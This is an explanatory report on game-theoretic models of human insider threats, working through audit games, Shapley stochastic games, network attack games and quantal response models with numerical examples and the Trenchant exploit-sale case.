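# Game-Theoretic Models of Insider Threats

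## What an insider threat is and what a game model of it contains

An insider threat is harm to an organisation from someone it has trusted with access, such as an employee or a contractor. The harm may be theft, fraud, sabotage or a leak. Researchers have approached the problem through psychology and through software that looks for unusual behaviour. Since at least 2008, some have also modelled it as a game, which is a situation where each side's best choice depends on what the other side does. In these models the organisation, or the administrator acting for it, is the defender, and the insider is the opponent. Researchers usually use the models to work out how often the defender should check on people, what protections to install, and how to respond after an attack.

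Insiders do harm for different reasons, and a model must change with the reason. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) covers three kinds of insider. A malicious insider deliberately steals for himself. An inadvertent insider causes a leak without realising it, for instance by clicking a phishing link or misconfiguring a system. A corrupt insider sells his help to an outsider.

Each kind has its own payoff, a number that records how good an outcome is for a player. Suppose the insider takes or leaks a share *g* of the organisation's resource, at a cost to himself of *c* per unit. The malicious insider's payoff is then *xg* − *cg*, where *x* is the fraction of the time that the organisation, rather than an outside attacker, controls the resource. The payoff depends on *x* because he can steal only what his employer still holds. The corrupt insider's payoff is *rg* − *cg*, where *r* is the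 outsider's rate of pay, so he takes part whenever the pay exceeds the cost, regardless of how much his employer still controls. The inadvertent insider's payoff is always zero, because he does not know that he is in a game. This is more a modelling convenience than a theory of carelessness. It gives him no reason to prefer one action to another, so the defender cannot influence him through incentives.

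Jiao and colleagues leave out revenge because they consider it irrational and hard to model. That seems a mistake. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, found that revenge was a motive in 84% of 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders. Game theory can also accommodate revenge. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in their encyclopedia article *Game Theory*, define a payoff as a measure of how desirable an outcome is to a player "for whatever reason", so a model can give a fired technician a higher payoff the more money his former employer loses.

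### What sets insiders apart

Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris that builds hacking tools for the US government and its allies. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026), he stole eight components of these tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. His contracts promised up to $4 million, of which he received about $1.3 million. He counts as a corrupt insider even though he approached the broker himself. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* (2026), citing court documents, reports that he wrote to the broker under a false name in April 2022.

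Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet, which an outside attacker would first have had to get into. Williams already had "super user" rights on that network and copied the code onto a portable drive. In the sabotage cases, too, 90% of the insiders had been given privileged access when they were hired. But access can also outlast the job. Moore and colleagues found that 59% of the saboteurs were former employees and that 57% had no authorised access at the time of the attack; many had prepared hidden accounts or other ways in before they left. So "legitimate access" in the definition of an insider has to include access that was once legitimate. The cases date from 1996 to 2002, and Moore and colleagues warn against generalising from them with any confidence, so the percentages are best read as describing known saboteurs, not insiders in general.

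Liu, Wang and Camp (2008), in *Game-theoretic modeling and analysis of insider threats*, point out that an insider can also know the target system better than an external attacker does, and so can more easily defeat controls designed mainly to stop external attackers. In July 2025, for example, Williams explained to the FBI in a voluntary interview the most likely way to take code off the secure network without triggering the internal detection systems, and he later admitted that he had used this method.

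An insider who steals from a company may still work there and take part in the investigation, whereas the company can hope it has locked out an outside intruder. When Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code, it launched an internal inquiry and had Williams oversee the person running it. The inquiry concluded that the secure network was sound, except that a former employee had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. The company later fired a developer who worked under Williams, and prosecutors say Williams stood by while the man took the blame. The court documents do not address whether Williams steered suspicion toward the developer, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* (2026). In June 2025, while the FBI was investigating, Williams signed a contract to sell one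 more tool.

Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019) conclude in *Insider threat modeling* that an organisation that has discovered a leak but not the leaker may be unable to prevent the next leak, whatever controls it adds. An insider therefore has reason to stay hidden not only to avoid punishment but also to keep the opportunity to leak again. A model that treats discovering the leak and identifying the leaker as the same event will miss the second reason.

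### The parts of a game

To model an insider threat as a game, an analyst has to specify the players, their possible actions and payoffs, what each player knows when choosing, and the order in which they move. Each of these choices involves judging what to leave out.

Most insider models have two players, and treating the organisation as one of them assumes that everyone on its side has the same goal. That assumption failed in the Trenchant case, where the insider was overseeing the organisation's own investigation. Payoffs are even harder to specify because there is little evidence about them. Many organisations disclose insider incidents only when the law requires it, as Joshi and colleagues note, so an analyst often has to rely on judgement about what a theft would cost or what an employee would risk for the money. When outcomes are uncertain, the model uses the expected payoff, which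 is the average payoff over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

In game theory, two players move simultaneously if each chooses without knowing what the other has chosen, even if they act at different times. An audit on Monday and a theft on Friday are simultaneous if the thief has not heard about the audit. If he has heard, the game is sequential, and he can take the audit into account. A player's strategy is a complete plan of what he will do at every point where he might have to decide, given what he will know by then. One player may also know less than the other after both have moved. In Liu and colleagues' model, the administrator is unsure what state the computer system is in because she cannot see the insider's action.

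Analysts usually add two assumptions about the players. The first is rationality, which here means only that each player picks whatever gives them the best expected payoff, given what they expect the others to do. The second is that the structure of the game is common knowledge, meaning that all the players know it, know that the others know it, and so on without end. This is much stronger than everyone knowing something. Suppose everyone in an office noticed that the access logs stopped working in March, but each person thought nobody else had. The failure would not be common knowledge even though they all knew about it, and a thief among them would behave differently if it were.

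### The audit game

The following example was made up for this report. Its numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy and do not describe a real organisation. The example is an inspection game, a type of model that analysts have also applied to tax evasion, fare dodging and arms control.

An administrator decides whether to audit an insider's activity. The insider either steals or waits, without knowing her decision. They play the game once. The table gives the insider's payoffs.

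| | Administrator audits | Administrator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Insider steals** | −10 | +5 |
| **Insider waits** | +1 | 0 |

Each cell needs only one number, the insider's payoff, because the game is zero-sum and the administrator's payoff is the same number with the sign reversed. The organisation therefore loses 5 from an unaudited theft and gains 10 from catching a thief. It loses 1 in staff time and annoyance when an audit finds nothing. The insider would gain nothing from such an audit in real life, but a zero-sum game has to count the organisation's loss as +1 for the insider.

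No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the administrator is sure to audit, the insider waits. If the insider is sure to wait, auditing is wasted effort, so the administrator stops. The insider then steals, and the administrator wants to audit again. To avoid this cycle, each player has to be unpredictable, which means using a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with set probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, mixed or not, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

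Suppose the administrator audits with probability *p*. The insider then expects −10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 15*p* from stealing, and *p* from waiting. If stealing pays more he will always steal, and if waiting pays more he will always wait, and neither is stable. He will mix only if the two are equal:

5 − 15*p* = *p*, so *p* = 5/16 = 0.3125.

The same reasoning gives the insider's side. If he steals with probability *q*, his expected payoff is −10*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 11*q* when she audits and 5*q* when she does not. The administrator, who wants his payoff to be low, will mix only if these are equal:

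1 − 11*q* = 5*q*, so *q* = 1/16 = 0.0625.

In equilibrium, then, she audits a little under a third of the time and he steals about once in sixteen opportunities. The insider's expected payoff is 0.3125, and this number is the value of the game: the payoff that each side can guarantee by playing its best mixed strategy. For the administrator it is a ceiling on losses. As long as she audits at the right rate, the organisation loses 0.3125 on average whether the insider steals, waits or tosses a coin. If she never audited she could lose 5, and if she always audited she could lose 1. (It is a coincidence of these numbers that the value equals the audit rate. It happens because a fruitless audit costs exactly 1.)

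About 94% of that loss comes from auditing an insider who was doing nothing wrong. Theft adds little because, on average, the organisation loses about 0.21 to thefts it doesn't audit and regains about 0.20 from those it catches.

If the administrator audits 25% of the time instead of 31.25%, a rational insider steals at every opportunity and the organisation loses 1.25 on average, four times the value of the game. If she errs by the same amount in the other direction, auditing 37.5% of the time, he waits and the average loss is only 0.375. With these payoffs, an administrator who is unsure of the right rate should err towards auditing too often.

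A less intuitive result appears when the prize grows. Call the insider's gain from an unaudited theft *G*, his penalty if she audits *L*, and the cost of a fruitless audit *k*. The equilibrium probabilities are

audit: *G* / (*G* + *L* + *k*)  and  steal: *k* / (*G* + *L* + *k*).

If *G* doubles from 5 to 10, the audit rate rises to about 0.48, but the theft rate falls from 0.0625 to about 0.048. The insider steals at the rate that leaves the administrator indifferent between auditing and not auditing. When the administrator has more to lose from a theft, a lower theft rate is enough to make auditing worthwhile. The organisation is still worse off, since the value rises to about 0.48, so an administrator who saw only the falling number of thefts would wrongly conclude that the situation had improved.

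Published models are richer than the audit game. Liu and colleagues' model is a stochastic game, in which the players' actions also change the state of the system and so the situation they face next. But the audit game shares several simplifications with that model that Joshi and colleagues dispute. The audit game assumes common knowledge of both sides' payoffs, although an organisation rarely knows what its employees want or what they believe about it. It has a single attacker, although several insiders might act together or separately, or on behalf of someone outside. Its payoffs are immediate and exactly opposed, whereas Williams was to collect his money in stages, and he received roughly $1.3 million but must pay $11.3 million in restitution, according to Zero Day. It also starts with no defences in place, although most organisations already have some and the insider has had time to study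 them.

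## The zero-sum stochastic game

The audit game ends after one decision, but an insider can wait and steal later, and a theft now may make later thefts easier. A stochastic game models both players' decisions over time. The survey *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy* (Manshaei, Zhu et al., 2013) reports that researchers commonly use zero-sum stochastic games to model intrusion detection, with one attacker facing one defender.

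### Planning for the worst

An administrator rarely knows how much an insider has found out about her defences. A zero-sum model lets her plan as if he had found out everything. In the audit game, she could publish her audit rate of 31.25% and the organisation would still lose no more than 0.3125 on average, as long as she kept secret whether she would audit that day. Peter Williams knew Trenchant's detection systems well enough to tell the FBI how to avoid them, so it would have been rash to assume that he was ignorant of them.

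The guarantee also does not depend on what the insider wants. The administrator can fill in the table with the organisation's own losses and choose the audit rate that minimises the worst-case average loss. An insider can then cause at most that average loss, whether he is greedy or vengeful. Critics' objection that the model takes the insider's goals as known matters more for the theft rate, which is a prediction about him and assumes that he wants the opposite of what she wants. The guarantee fails if he can do something that the table leaves out, or if a theft causes a larger loss than she estimated.

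Liu and colleagues built their model on a "non-deterministic state machine", which they think can describe most computing systems. A state machine is always in one of a set of conditions, called states, and moves between them when someone acts on it. It is non-deterministic if the same action can lead to different states, as when guessing a password sometimes works. An insider who creates a hidden account has stolen nothing yet, but he has moved the system into a state where he can steal more. A one-shot game cannot represent such a step, because its whole benefit comes later.

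### Shapley's recursion

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley defined stochastic games in 1953. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe his as the first general dynamic model of a game. A zero-sum stochastic game between an insider and an administrator has five ingredients:

- a finite set of states, written *s*;
- a finite set of actions for each player, with *a* for the insider's action and *b* for the administrator's;
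- a payoff *r*(*s*, *a*, *b*) to the insider, which is also the administrator's loss;
- a transition probability *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*), the chance that the next state is *s*′;
- a discount factor *δ*, at least 0 and less than 1, by which both players multiply payoffs for each period they have to wait.

*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) sets out the standard version, in which both players know the current state. They choose their actions simultaneously, the insider receives his payoff from the administrator, and each player then learns what the other did. The next state is drawn at random according to *T*, both players learn it, and they choose again.

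The discount factor can represent impatience, since money now is worth more than money next year, or the probability that the game continues. Instead of discounting, Shapley's own version had some chance of ending after every period, whatever the players did (Kalogiannis, 2021, *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*). If no single payoff is larger than *M* and the game always has at least a probability *e* of ending, the expected total cannot exceed *M*/*e*, so it is finite. For an insider, the chance of the game ending can represent the chance of changing jobs.

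Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, proved that every such game has a value in each state and that each player has an optimal strategy that is stationary, meaning it depends only on the current state. An administrator following such a strategy needs only one set of audit probabilities per state, regardless of how the system got there or how many periods have passed.

The values satisfy one equation for each state:

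*v*(*s*) = val [ *r*(*s*, *a*, *b*) + *δ* Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*) *v*(*s*′) ].

The brackets contain an ordinary payoff table, with one cell for each pair of actions. Each cell holds the immediate payoff plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The symbol "val" means the value of that table when the players play it once, as in the audit game. Shapley thus turned one long game into a set of one-shot games, though the method is somewhat circular because the tables include the values the analyst is trying to find.

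She can resolve this circularity by guessing repeatedly. She starts with any numbers for the values, solves the tables, and uses the results as her next guess. A table's value changes by no more than the largest change in any of its cells. The cells multiply any error in the guesses by *δ*, so if *δ* is 0.8, each round reduces the largest error by at least a fifth. The guesses therefore converge to the same values from any starting point.

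A zero-sum discounted game can have several equilibria, all with the same value (*Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement*, 2016). An administrator who has found one optimal strategy can therefore stop looking, because no other would give her a better guarantee.

### The audit game over time

Suppose now that the administrator and the insider play the audit game every period. If she audits while he is stealing, he pays the penalty of 10, the organisation removes him and the game ends. In every other case they play again, with a discount factor of 0.8. Let *v* be the value of the game to the insider while he still has his job. The table becomes:

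| | Administrator audits | Administrator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Insider steals** | −10 | 5 + 0.8*v* |
| **Insider waits** | 1 + 0.8*v* | 0.8*v* |

If she audits with probability *p*, stealing gives him −10*p* + (1 − *p*)(5 + 0.8*v*) and waiting gives him *p* + 0.8*v*. In equilibrium the two are equal, as before, and here both must also equal *v*, since *v* is what the game is worth to him. The expression for waiting gives *v* = *p* + 0.8*v*, so *v* = 5*p*. Putting 4*p* in place of 0.8*v* in the expression for stealing gives

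−10*p* + (1 − *p*)(5 + 4*p*) = 5*p*, which simplifies to 4*p*² + 16*p* − 5 = 0.

The only positive solution is *p* = (−16 + √336)/8, or about 0.291, and the value is 5*p*, or about 1.456. His theft probability *q* must also leave the administrator indifferent. His expected payoff is −10*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 + 0.8*v*) if she audits and 5*q* + 0.8*v* if she does not. Setting these equal gives *q* = 1/(16 + 0.8*v*), or about 0.058.

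Both rates are a little lower than in the one-shot game because a thief who gets caught now loses his future in the job as well as paying the penalty. That future is worth 0.8*v*, about 1.165, so the result is the same as in a one-shot game with a penalty of 11.165. If the organisation fined thieves but never removed them, the players would repeat the one-shot game, and the value of the repeated game would be 0.3125/(1 − 0.8), or 1.5625. Removal saves the organisation about 7% of that.

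The model may exaggerate even this modest saving. About 88% of the game's value is the cost of fruitless audits, which a real employee would not miss, so the model may overstate how much the insider fears removal. It also assumes that the organisation's losses stop when he leaves, but they would continue if it hired a replacement who faced the same temptation.

Shapley's iteration reaches the same answer without any algebra. It starts from a guess of zero, which makes the table the original audit game, with a value of 0.3125. In the second round the future is worth 0.8 × 0.3125 = 0.25, so the cells become −10, 5.25, 1.25 and 0.25. The audit rate for that table is 5/16.25, or about 0.308, and adding the 0.25 gives a value of about 0.558. The third round gives 0.750 and the tenth 1.325, and the gap to 1.456 shrinks by a little over a fifth each round. Each early value is also the value of a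 short game, so 0.558 is the value of a game that lasts exactly two periods.

The discount factor has a large effect on the advice:

| Discount factor | Audit rate | Theft rate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.313 | 0.063 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.291 | 0.058 | 1.46 |
| 0.95 | 0.243 | 0.049 | 4.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.158 | 0.032 | 15.80 |

The value rises because it sums losses over a longer future, but the loss per period falls. An insider who expects to stay for a long time has more to lose, so fewer audits are enough to deter him. An employee on his last day has no future in the job to lose, so the one-shot game applies again. If the discount factor had been 0.99 until then, the administrator should roughly double her audit rate for that day.

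(Readers who consult the mathematical papers will find smaller values. Renault, like Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, multiplies every payoff by 1 − *δ*, which turns the total into an average per period. On that scale the game with a discount factor of 0.8 has a value of 0.291.)

If 0.8 is the chance that the insider stays in his job for another period, then with these invented numbers about 24% of insiders would steal at least once before leaving, and the administrator would catch about 8%. The insider does not choose when he leaves, and the organisation can remove him only by catching him in the act. A more realistic model would let him resign with what he has and let the administrator dismiss him on suspicion. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (Feng and Guo, 2026) analyses games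 in which either player can stop and the discount factor varies with the state. A version of Shapley's equation still gives a value and a stationary equilibrium for these games, but the paper does not apply it to insiders.

In the audit game, an administrator who plans for the worst case audits 29.1% of the time. If the insider is honest and never steals, she still loses 1.456 in wasted audits, exactly as much as she would lose to a clever thief. If she knew he was honest, she could skip the audits and lose nothing. Joshi and colleagues list this conservatism among the long-standing complaints about game theory in security. How serious it is depends on how many employees are potential thieves, which the model does not include.

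### From one state to a network

The repeated audit game has only one state in which any player has a decision to make. *Game Strategies in Network Security* (Lye and Wing, 2002), published six years before Liu and colleagues' insider game, models something closer to a real system. Its attacker comes from the internet, but the model shows what information an analyst must supply to get advice about a network from Shapley's framework, and how much of that information may be guesswork.

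Lye and Wing's network has a public web server, a private file server and a private workstation. A state records which programs run on each machine, whether someone has taken over a user account, whether someone has stolen or corrupted the data, and how much traffic each link carries. Even for three machines, this gives about 4 billion combinations. They kept 18, chosen by hand because they belonged to three attack scenarios.

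In the first story, the attacker takes over the web server, defaces the website and leaves. In the second, he uses the server to flood the internal network with traffic until it stops working. In the third and most damaging, he installs a program called a sniffer that records the passwords of people using the network, and comes back later to collect them. He then cracks the workstation's root password, which gives him full control of the machine, and steals the financial data stored there.

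Payoffs are measured in minutes of the administrator's time. Removing a compromised account and restarting the web service takes her 10 minutes, so an attacker who forces her to do it earns 10. The university's network manager supplied figures like this. No repair can bring back stolen data, so Lye and Wing gave stealing it an arbitrarily high payoff of 999. They set the transition probabilities by intuition. For instance, they gave an attack in progress a 0.5 chance of taking over the web server, and an attempt to crack the workstation's password a 0.9 chance of success. They suggest that in practice, case studies, statistics and simulations could provide these probabilities.

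In a few transitions, the administrator loses more or less than the attacker gains, so the game is general-sum. Shapley's theorem does not cover such games, but according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Fink later proved that they too have equilibria in stationary strategies. Lye and Wing found one by numerical optimisation, which took about 45 minutes on a computer of the time.

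Lye and Wing's most concrete advice is for the administrator after the attacker has taken over the web server. She should remove the compromised account with probability 0.67, install a program to detect sniffers with probability 0.19, and otherwise do nothing. When she acts, she therefore removes the account about 78% of the time. (Lye and Wing print 88% for this and 22% for the alternative, which add up to more than 100%.) They conclude that she should clean up at once and not "play" with the attacker. They also find that the attacker should usually deface the website and leave, because staying to install a sniffer gives her a chance to notice him.

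Leaving out inaction makes the advice easier to read but changes the strategy. The attacker's most likely choice in that state is to do nothing, with probability 0.57, and if an action used more than half the time is removed, the remaining strategies may not form an equilibrium. The advice to clean up quickly also depends on payoffs that omit the benefit of catching the attacker. Lye and Wing mention that the sniffer detector could be a step towards catching him, which would be worth more to the administrator, but they don't include this in her payoffs. For an insider this omission would be serious, because he would keep his job if the organisation restored the server without identifying him.

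The values of the states are more useful, because they show where an attack becomes dangerous. Normal operation is worth 210 minutes to the attacker, a web server with a sniffer on it 716, and a workstation under his control 1,066. An employee who already has full rights on the workstation would start in roughly that last state. By these numbers, he threatens about five times as much damage as a stranger on the internet. The exact ratio means little because it depends largely on the arbitrary 999, but one would expect a large ratio when the insider can skip most of the steps that an outsider has to risk.

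Lye and Wing gave up the zero-sum assumption, but the two players' values are still nearly opposite in most states. In normal operation, for example, the attacker's value is 210.2 and the administrator's is −206.8. This is almost inevitable because most of his gains are defined as her repair time. Among states where both players still have something to decide, the gap is largest after she has installed the detector on a server with a sniffer, when he expects to gain 148 and she expects to lose 185.

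Lye and Wing also chose a general-sum game because it may have several equilibria, and finding more of them would teach the administrator more about how the attacker might behave. They write that a zero-sum game would always have a single equilibrium, but only its value has to be unique. Multiple equilibria in a general-sum game also have a drawback they overlook. If the attacker follows a different equilibrium from the one the administrator prepared for, her strategy may guarantee nothing in particular, whereas in a zero-sum game her equilibrium strategy limits her losses whatever he does. An administrator who wants protection more than insight therefore has a good reason to accept the cruder payoffs of a zero-sum game.

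### The insider game

Liu and colleagues applied stochastic games to insider threats in 2008, calling their model an "insider game". According to their abstract, the aim was to predict an insider's moves and identify the best response. They computed equilibrium strategies for both players and demonstrated the model on a real incident. The abstract does not name the incident or give the states, payoffs or strategies. In 2019, Joshi and colleagues described the model as a two-player, zero-sum dynamic game.

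Going by the abstract, the administrator's uncertainty about the state of the system distinguishes the insider game. This is a sensible addition, because an employee copying files that he works with every day may not cause any unusual traffic. A stranger who breaks into a web server often does, which is how Lye and Wing's administrator comes to suspect an attack.

The demonstration on a real incident is limited evidence for the model. A single case can show that an analyst can describe an insider's behaviour in the model's terms, but not how often the model would correctly predict what the next insider does, especially if the analyst knew the outcome when choosing the payoffs.

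The same researchers soon moved from predicting insiders' behavior towards influencing it. IU IoT House's *Publications about 'Insider Threat'*, which lists work from Jean Camp's research group at Indiana University, includes papers by Liu, Wang and Camp on budget-based access control from 2010 and on incentives from 2011 and 2012.

### When the administrator cannot see the state

Hidden actions alone cause little difficulty for Shapley's method because, as Attia and Oliu-Barton point out, players in a discounted game do not need to observe each other's past actions. In the repeated audit game, the administrator may never learn that the insider stole on a day when she did not audit. This does not change her best audit rate, because both players know that he still works there, and that is the only fact that matters for the future.

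Hidden actions that change the state are a problem for this model. *Shapley-Snow kernels, multiparameter eigenvalue problems and stochastic games* (2018) attributes the existence of optimal stationary strategies to the assumption that the players observe the current state. Without that assumption, an administrator who cannot tell whether there is a back door cannot follow an instruction such as "audit more often if there is a back door."

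To illustrate the difficulty, suppose that in the audit game the insider's first unaudited theft also leaves a back door, which doubles his gain from every later unaudited theft from 5 to 10. An audit catches him only if he is stealing at that moment, and it does not reveal the back door. The game now has two non-terminal states, clean and compromised. If the administrator could see the state, then under Shapley's equations she would audit about 31% of the time when the system is clean and about 44% when it is compromised. The insider would steal about 5.6% of the time in the clean state and 4.4% in the compromised state.

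If she cannot see the state, she can only estimate the probability that the system is compromised. If the insider kept to those theft rates, the probability of a back door would be 5.6% after one period without an audit and about 44% after ten. Her estimate can be almost any number between 0 and 1, so she needs a rule that sets an audit rate for each possible estimate instead of just two rates.

The insider would not keep to those rates, because he knows whether the back door exists and she does not. If she audits at the rate for a clean system, he can exploit the back door, and if she audits at the higher rate, she wastes effort whenever the system is clean. His best theft rate therefore depends on what she believes, and her belief depends on how often she thinks he has been stealing, so an analyst has to solve for both together. The problem gets harder if she also hides some of her audits,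 because he must then estimate what she believes, and she must estimate his estimate. Shapley's recursion needs one number for each state, but here the analyst would need a value for every belief that either player might hold.

Lye and Wing avoided this problem by giving the administrator no actions to choose from when she hasn't noticed a compromised account. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it also prevents her from investigating a suspicion that may turn out to be wrong, as a worried administrator would want to do.

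Real incidents suggest that hidden states are common. Chung (2015), in *Game Theory with Learning for Cyber Security Monitoring*, studied attacks on the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The attackers mostly used stolen credentials or existing weaknesses, so they could look like legitimate users to the monitoring system. In one case the attacker logged in at 9:52, downloaded malicious software at 11:19 and tried to take full control of the machine a minute later. The download was the last good opportunity to stop him, but a malicious download looks like any other unless the monitoring system recognises the program.

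Chung therefore draws two diagrams of the same attack. The attacker's diagram distinguishes between well-known, rare and new malicious software. The defender's has fewer states, because she cannot tell rare or new malicious software from a harmless file. Chung reports that security staff noticed many of the incidents only after the damage was done, about 50% in one chapter and 62% in another. They also received about 140 alerts a day, most of them false alarms, so treating every alert as an attack was impractical.

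Uncertainty about the state is different from uncertainty about what the insider wants. An administrator who is unsure whether a back door exists can, at least in principle, search the system and find out, but no search will tell her whether an employee is greedy, careless or angry. Jiao and colleagues address this second kind of uncertainty with a defender who chooses a strategy without having to detect the insider's particular preferences. In a zero-sum model, the insider wants whatever hurts the organisation, so the administrator in the insider game knows his aim even when she is unsure what he has done.

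Chung's own remedy was to let the administrator learn from experience. In simulations based on the incident data, he compared the stochastic-game strategy with Q-learning, a method that adjusts a player's choices based on how well they have worked so far. The simplest version of Q-learning, which used no information about the opponent, limited damage better than the stochastic-game strategy when the attacker was less than fully rational. The attackers were simulated, so the result shows what can happen but provides little evidence about how real intruders behave.

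The audit game shows why a learner could do better. Suppose a reckless insider steals in every period. An administrator who keeps to the equilibrium audit rate of 29.1% loses 1.456 on average, as she would against any other insider. If she noticed the habit and audited in the next period, she would catch him and gain 10.

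## Insiders who do not choose perfectly: quantal response models and tests with people

The equilibrium audit rate assumes an insider who can tell a good risk from a bad one, but real thieves often seem worse at this. Peter Williams signed a contract to sell another of his employer's hacking tools while the FBI was investigating the earlier leaks, which is hard to explain as a careful weighing of the odds. If insiders misjudge risks, a defence designed for a perfect opponent may not suit them.

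In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium audit rate limits the organisation's average loss however badly the insider plays, but it does not limit the number of thefts. In the one-shot audit game, this audit rate leaves the insider indifferent between stealing and not stealing, so his payoffs give him no reason to keep to the equilibrium theft rate of 6%. If he decides by tossing a coin, about 34% of his opportunities end in a theft that the administrator doesn't audit, compared with about 4% in equilibrium. That increase would matter to an organisation with secrets to protect, but the average loss stays at 0.3125 because the game credits the administrator with 10 for every thief she catches.

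### Putting mistakes into the audit game

The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995. Players in this equilibrium choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always, and each correctly expects the other's error rates. The usual version is the logit form. If action *a* has an expected payoff of *U*(*a*), the player chooses it with probability

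*P*(*a*) = exp(*λU*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*λU*(*b*)),

where the sum covers every action *b* open to him, including *a* itself.

The number *λ* is the player's precision. At zero, he ignores payoffs and picks every action equally often. As *λ* grows, he chooses the best action almost every time, and in the audit game the result approaches the Nash equilibrium. In between, he makes small mistakes often and large ones rarely. With a precision of 0.5, he picks the better of two actions about 62% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the other, and about 92% of the time if it is worth 5 more. The value of *λ* depends on the units of the payoffs, so an analyst who switches from thousands of dollars to dollars has to divide *λ* by a thousand to describe the same person.

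In the audit game, stealing is worth 5 − 16*p* more to the insider than waiting, where *p* is the audit rate. Auditing is worth 16*q* − 1 more to the administrator than not auditing, where *q* is the theft rate. The logit form then gives

*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*λ*(5 − 16*p*))) and *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*λ*(16*q* − 1))).

Each rate depends on the other, so an analyst has to solve the two equations together. With a precision of 0.5 for both players, the administrator audits about 58% of the time and the insider steals about 10% of the time, compared with 31% and 6% in the Nash equilibrium.

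To see why both rates rise, suppose the administrator starts at the Nash audit rate. The insider is then indifferent between stealing and waiting, so he steals half the time. With so much theft, auditing is much better than not auditing, so she audits more, which makes stealing more dangerous and lowers the theft rate. The rates settle when waiting is worth about 4.3 more than stealing. He still steals by mistake about one time in ten, which is often enough to make auditing better by about 0.66. Because this advantage is small, the administrator also makes many mistakes and audits only a little more than half the time.

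The results for other levels of precision are less regular:

| Precision | Audit rate | Theft rate | Average loss to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.624 | 0.378 | −1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.582 | 0.104 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.059 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.348 | 0.055 | 0.32 |
| No mistakes (Nash) | 0.313 | 0.063 | 0.31 |

The organisation's loss is negative here, meaning it gains, because an insider who chooses imperfectly keeps stealing even when an audit is likely. The audit rate rises at first and then falls. The theft rate dips slightly below the Nash rate, so imperfect insiders do not always steal more.

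The table predicts how two fallible players will behave, so its audit rates should not be read as advice. An administrator can avoid making mistakes herself by letting a random number generator choose the audit days, even if the insider still makes them. Suppose she fixes one audit rate, he learns it, and he responds with a precision of 0.5. Her average loss is then lowest if she audits about 44% of the time. He steals about 27% of the time, and she comes out ahead by about 0.10 on average. This advice depends on the 10 she gains from catching him, which makes it worthwhile to leave him some incentive to steal. If she cared mainly about preventing theft, she would audit more.

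A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows an insider's precision, *λ*. The predicted audit rate ranges from 62% to 35% for *λ* between 0.1 and 5, so the choice of *λ* matters about as much as the payoffs. The model also assumes that players who choose poorly can still forecast each other's mistakes perfectly, which seems unlikely in real people.

### Detectors as players

In practice, software does much of the checking. *A game-based intrusion detection mechanism to confront internal attackers* (Kantzavelou and Katsikas, 2010) applies game theory to an intrusion detection system, software that looks for signs of an attack. A later paper, *A multiplayer game model to detect insiders in wireless sensor networks* (Kantzavelou, 2022), has two such systems and an insider as players. The players are fully rational, but the detection systems cannot determine with certainty what the insider has done.

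A wireless sensor network consists of many small devices that take measurements and send them by radio, for example to warn of a fire. In Kantzavelou's game, a legitimate user of one device either behaves normally or attacks. A local detector on the device labels him suspicious or trusted, and a global detector at the base station then admits or refuses his request.

The players repeat this game without end because the user is an insider who spends hours on the system every day. Refusing a request stops one attack but leaves the attacker in the game, whereas in the repeated audit game the organisation removed any thief it caught. Kantzavelou's assumption suits a workplace where software can block an action but only a manager can dismiss the person responsible. It fits less well with her description of a global detector that isolates compromised devices, since a user whose device is cut off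 can hardly carry on as before.

Kantzavelou ranks the eight possible outcomes for each player and turns the rankings into payoffs from 0 to 24. The user gets 24 for an attack that both detectors let through and 0 for an attack that the local detector flags and the global one refuses.

She reports two equilibria without randomness, but neither is a Nash equilibrium, because the user could gain by changing his choice. Her check misses this because it holds his choice fixed. In the first, the user attacks and both detectors respond correctly, but he could raise his payoff from 0 to 12 by behaving normally. In the second, he behaves normally and both detectors trust him, but he could raise his payoff from 21 to 24 by attacking.

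Kantzavelou also solved the game with Gambit, a program for computing equilibria, and this solution is correct. The local detector always reports that the user is trusted, but the global detector still refuses a quarter of the user's requests. If *e* is the refusal rate, the user's payoff is 6*e* + 24(1 − *e*) from attacking and 15*e* + 21(1 − *e*) from behaving normally. These are equal when *e* is 1/4. The same calculation with the global detector's payoffs gives an attack rate of one third. Kantzavelou presents this rate as an assumption about how the game starts, but it is also the only rate at which the global detector does equally well by refusing or granting a request, and so can randomise in equilibrium.

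This result is much less comforting than the two equilibria she calls "absolutely desirable". A quarter of all requests are attacks that get through, and a sixth are honest requests that the system refuses. The local detector contributes nothing, since it gives the same report every time, because in the game it never observes anything that separates an attack from normal use. A real detector makes errors, but an alarm that goes off more often during attacks still carries some information, and a model could include the detector's rates of missed attacks and false alarms.

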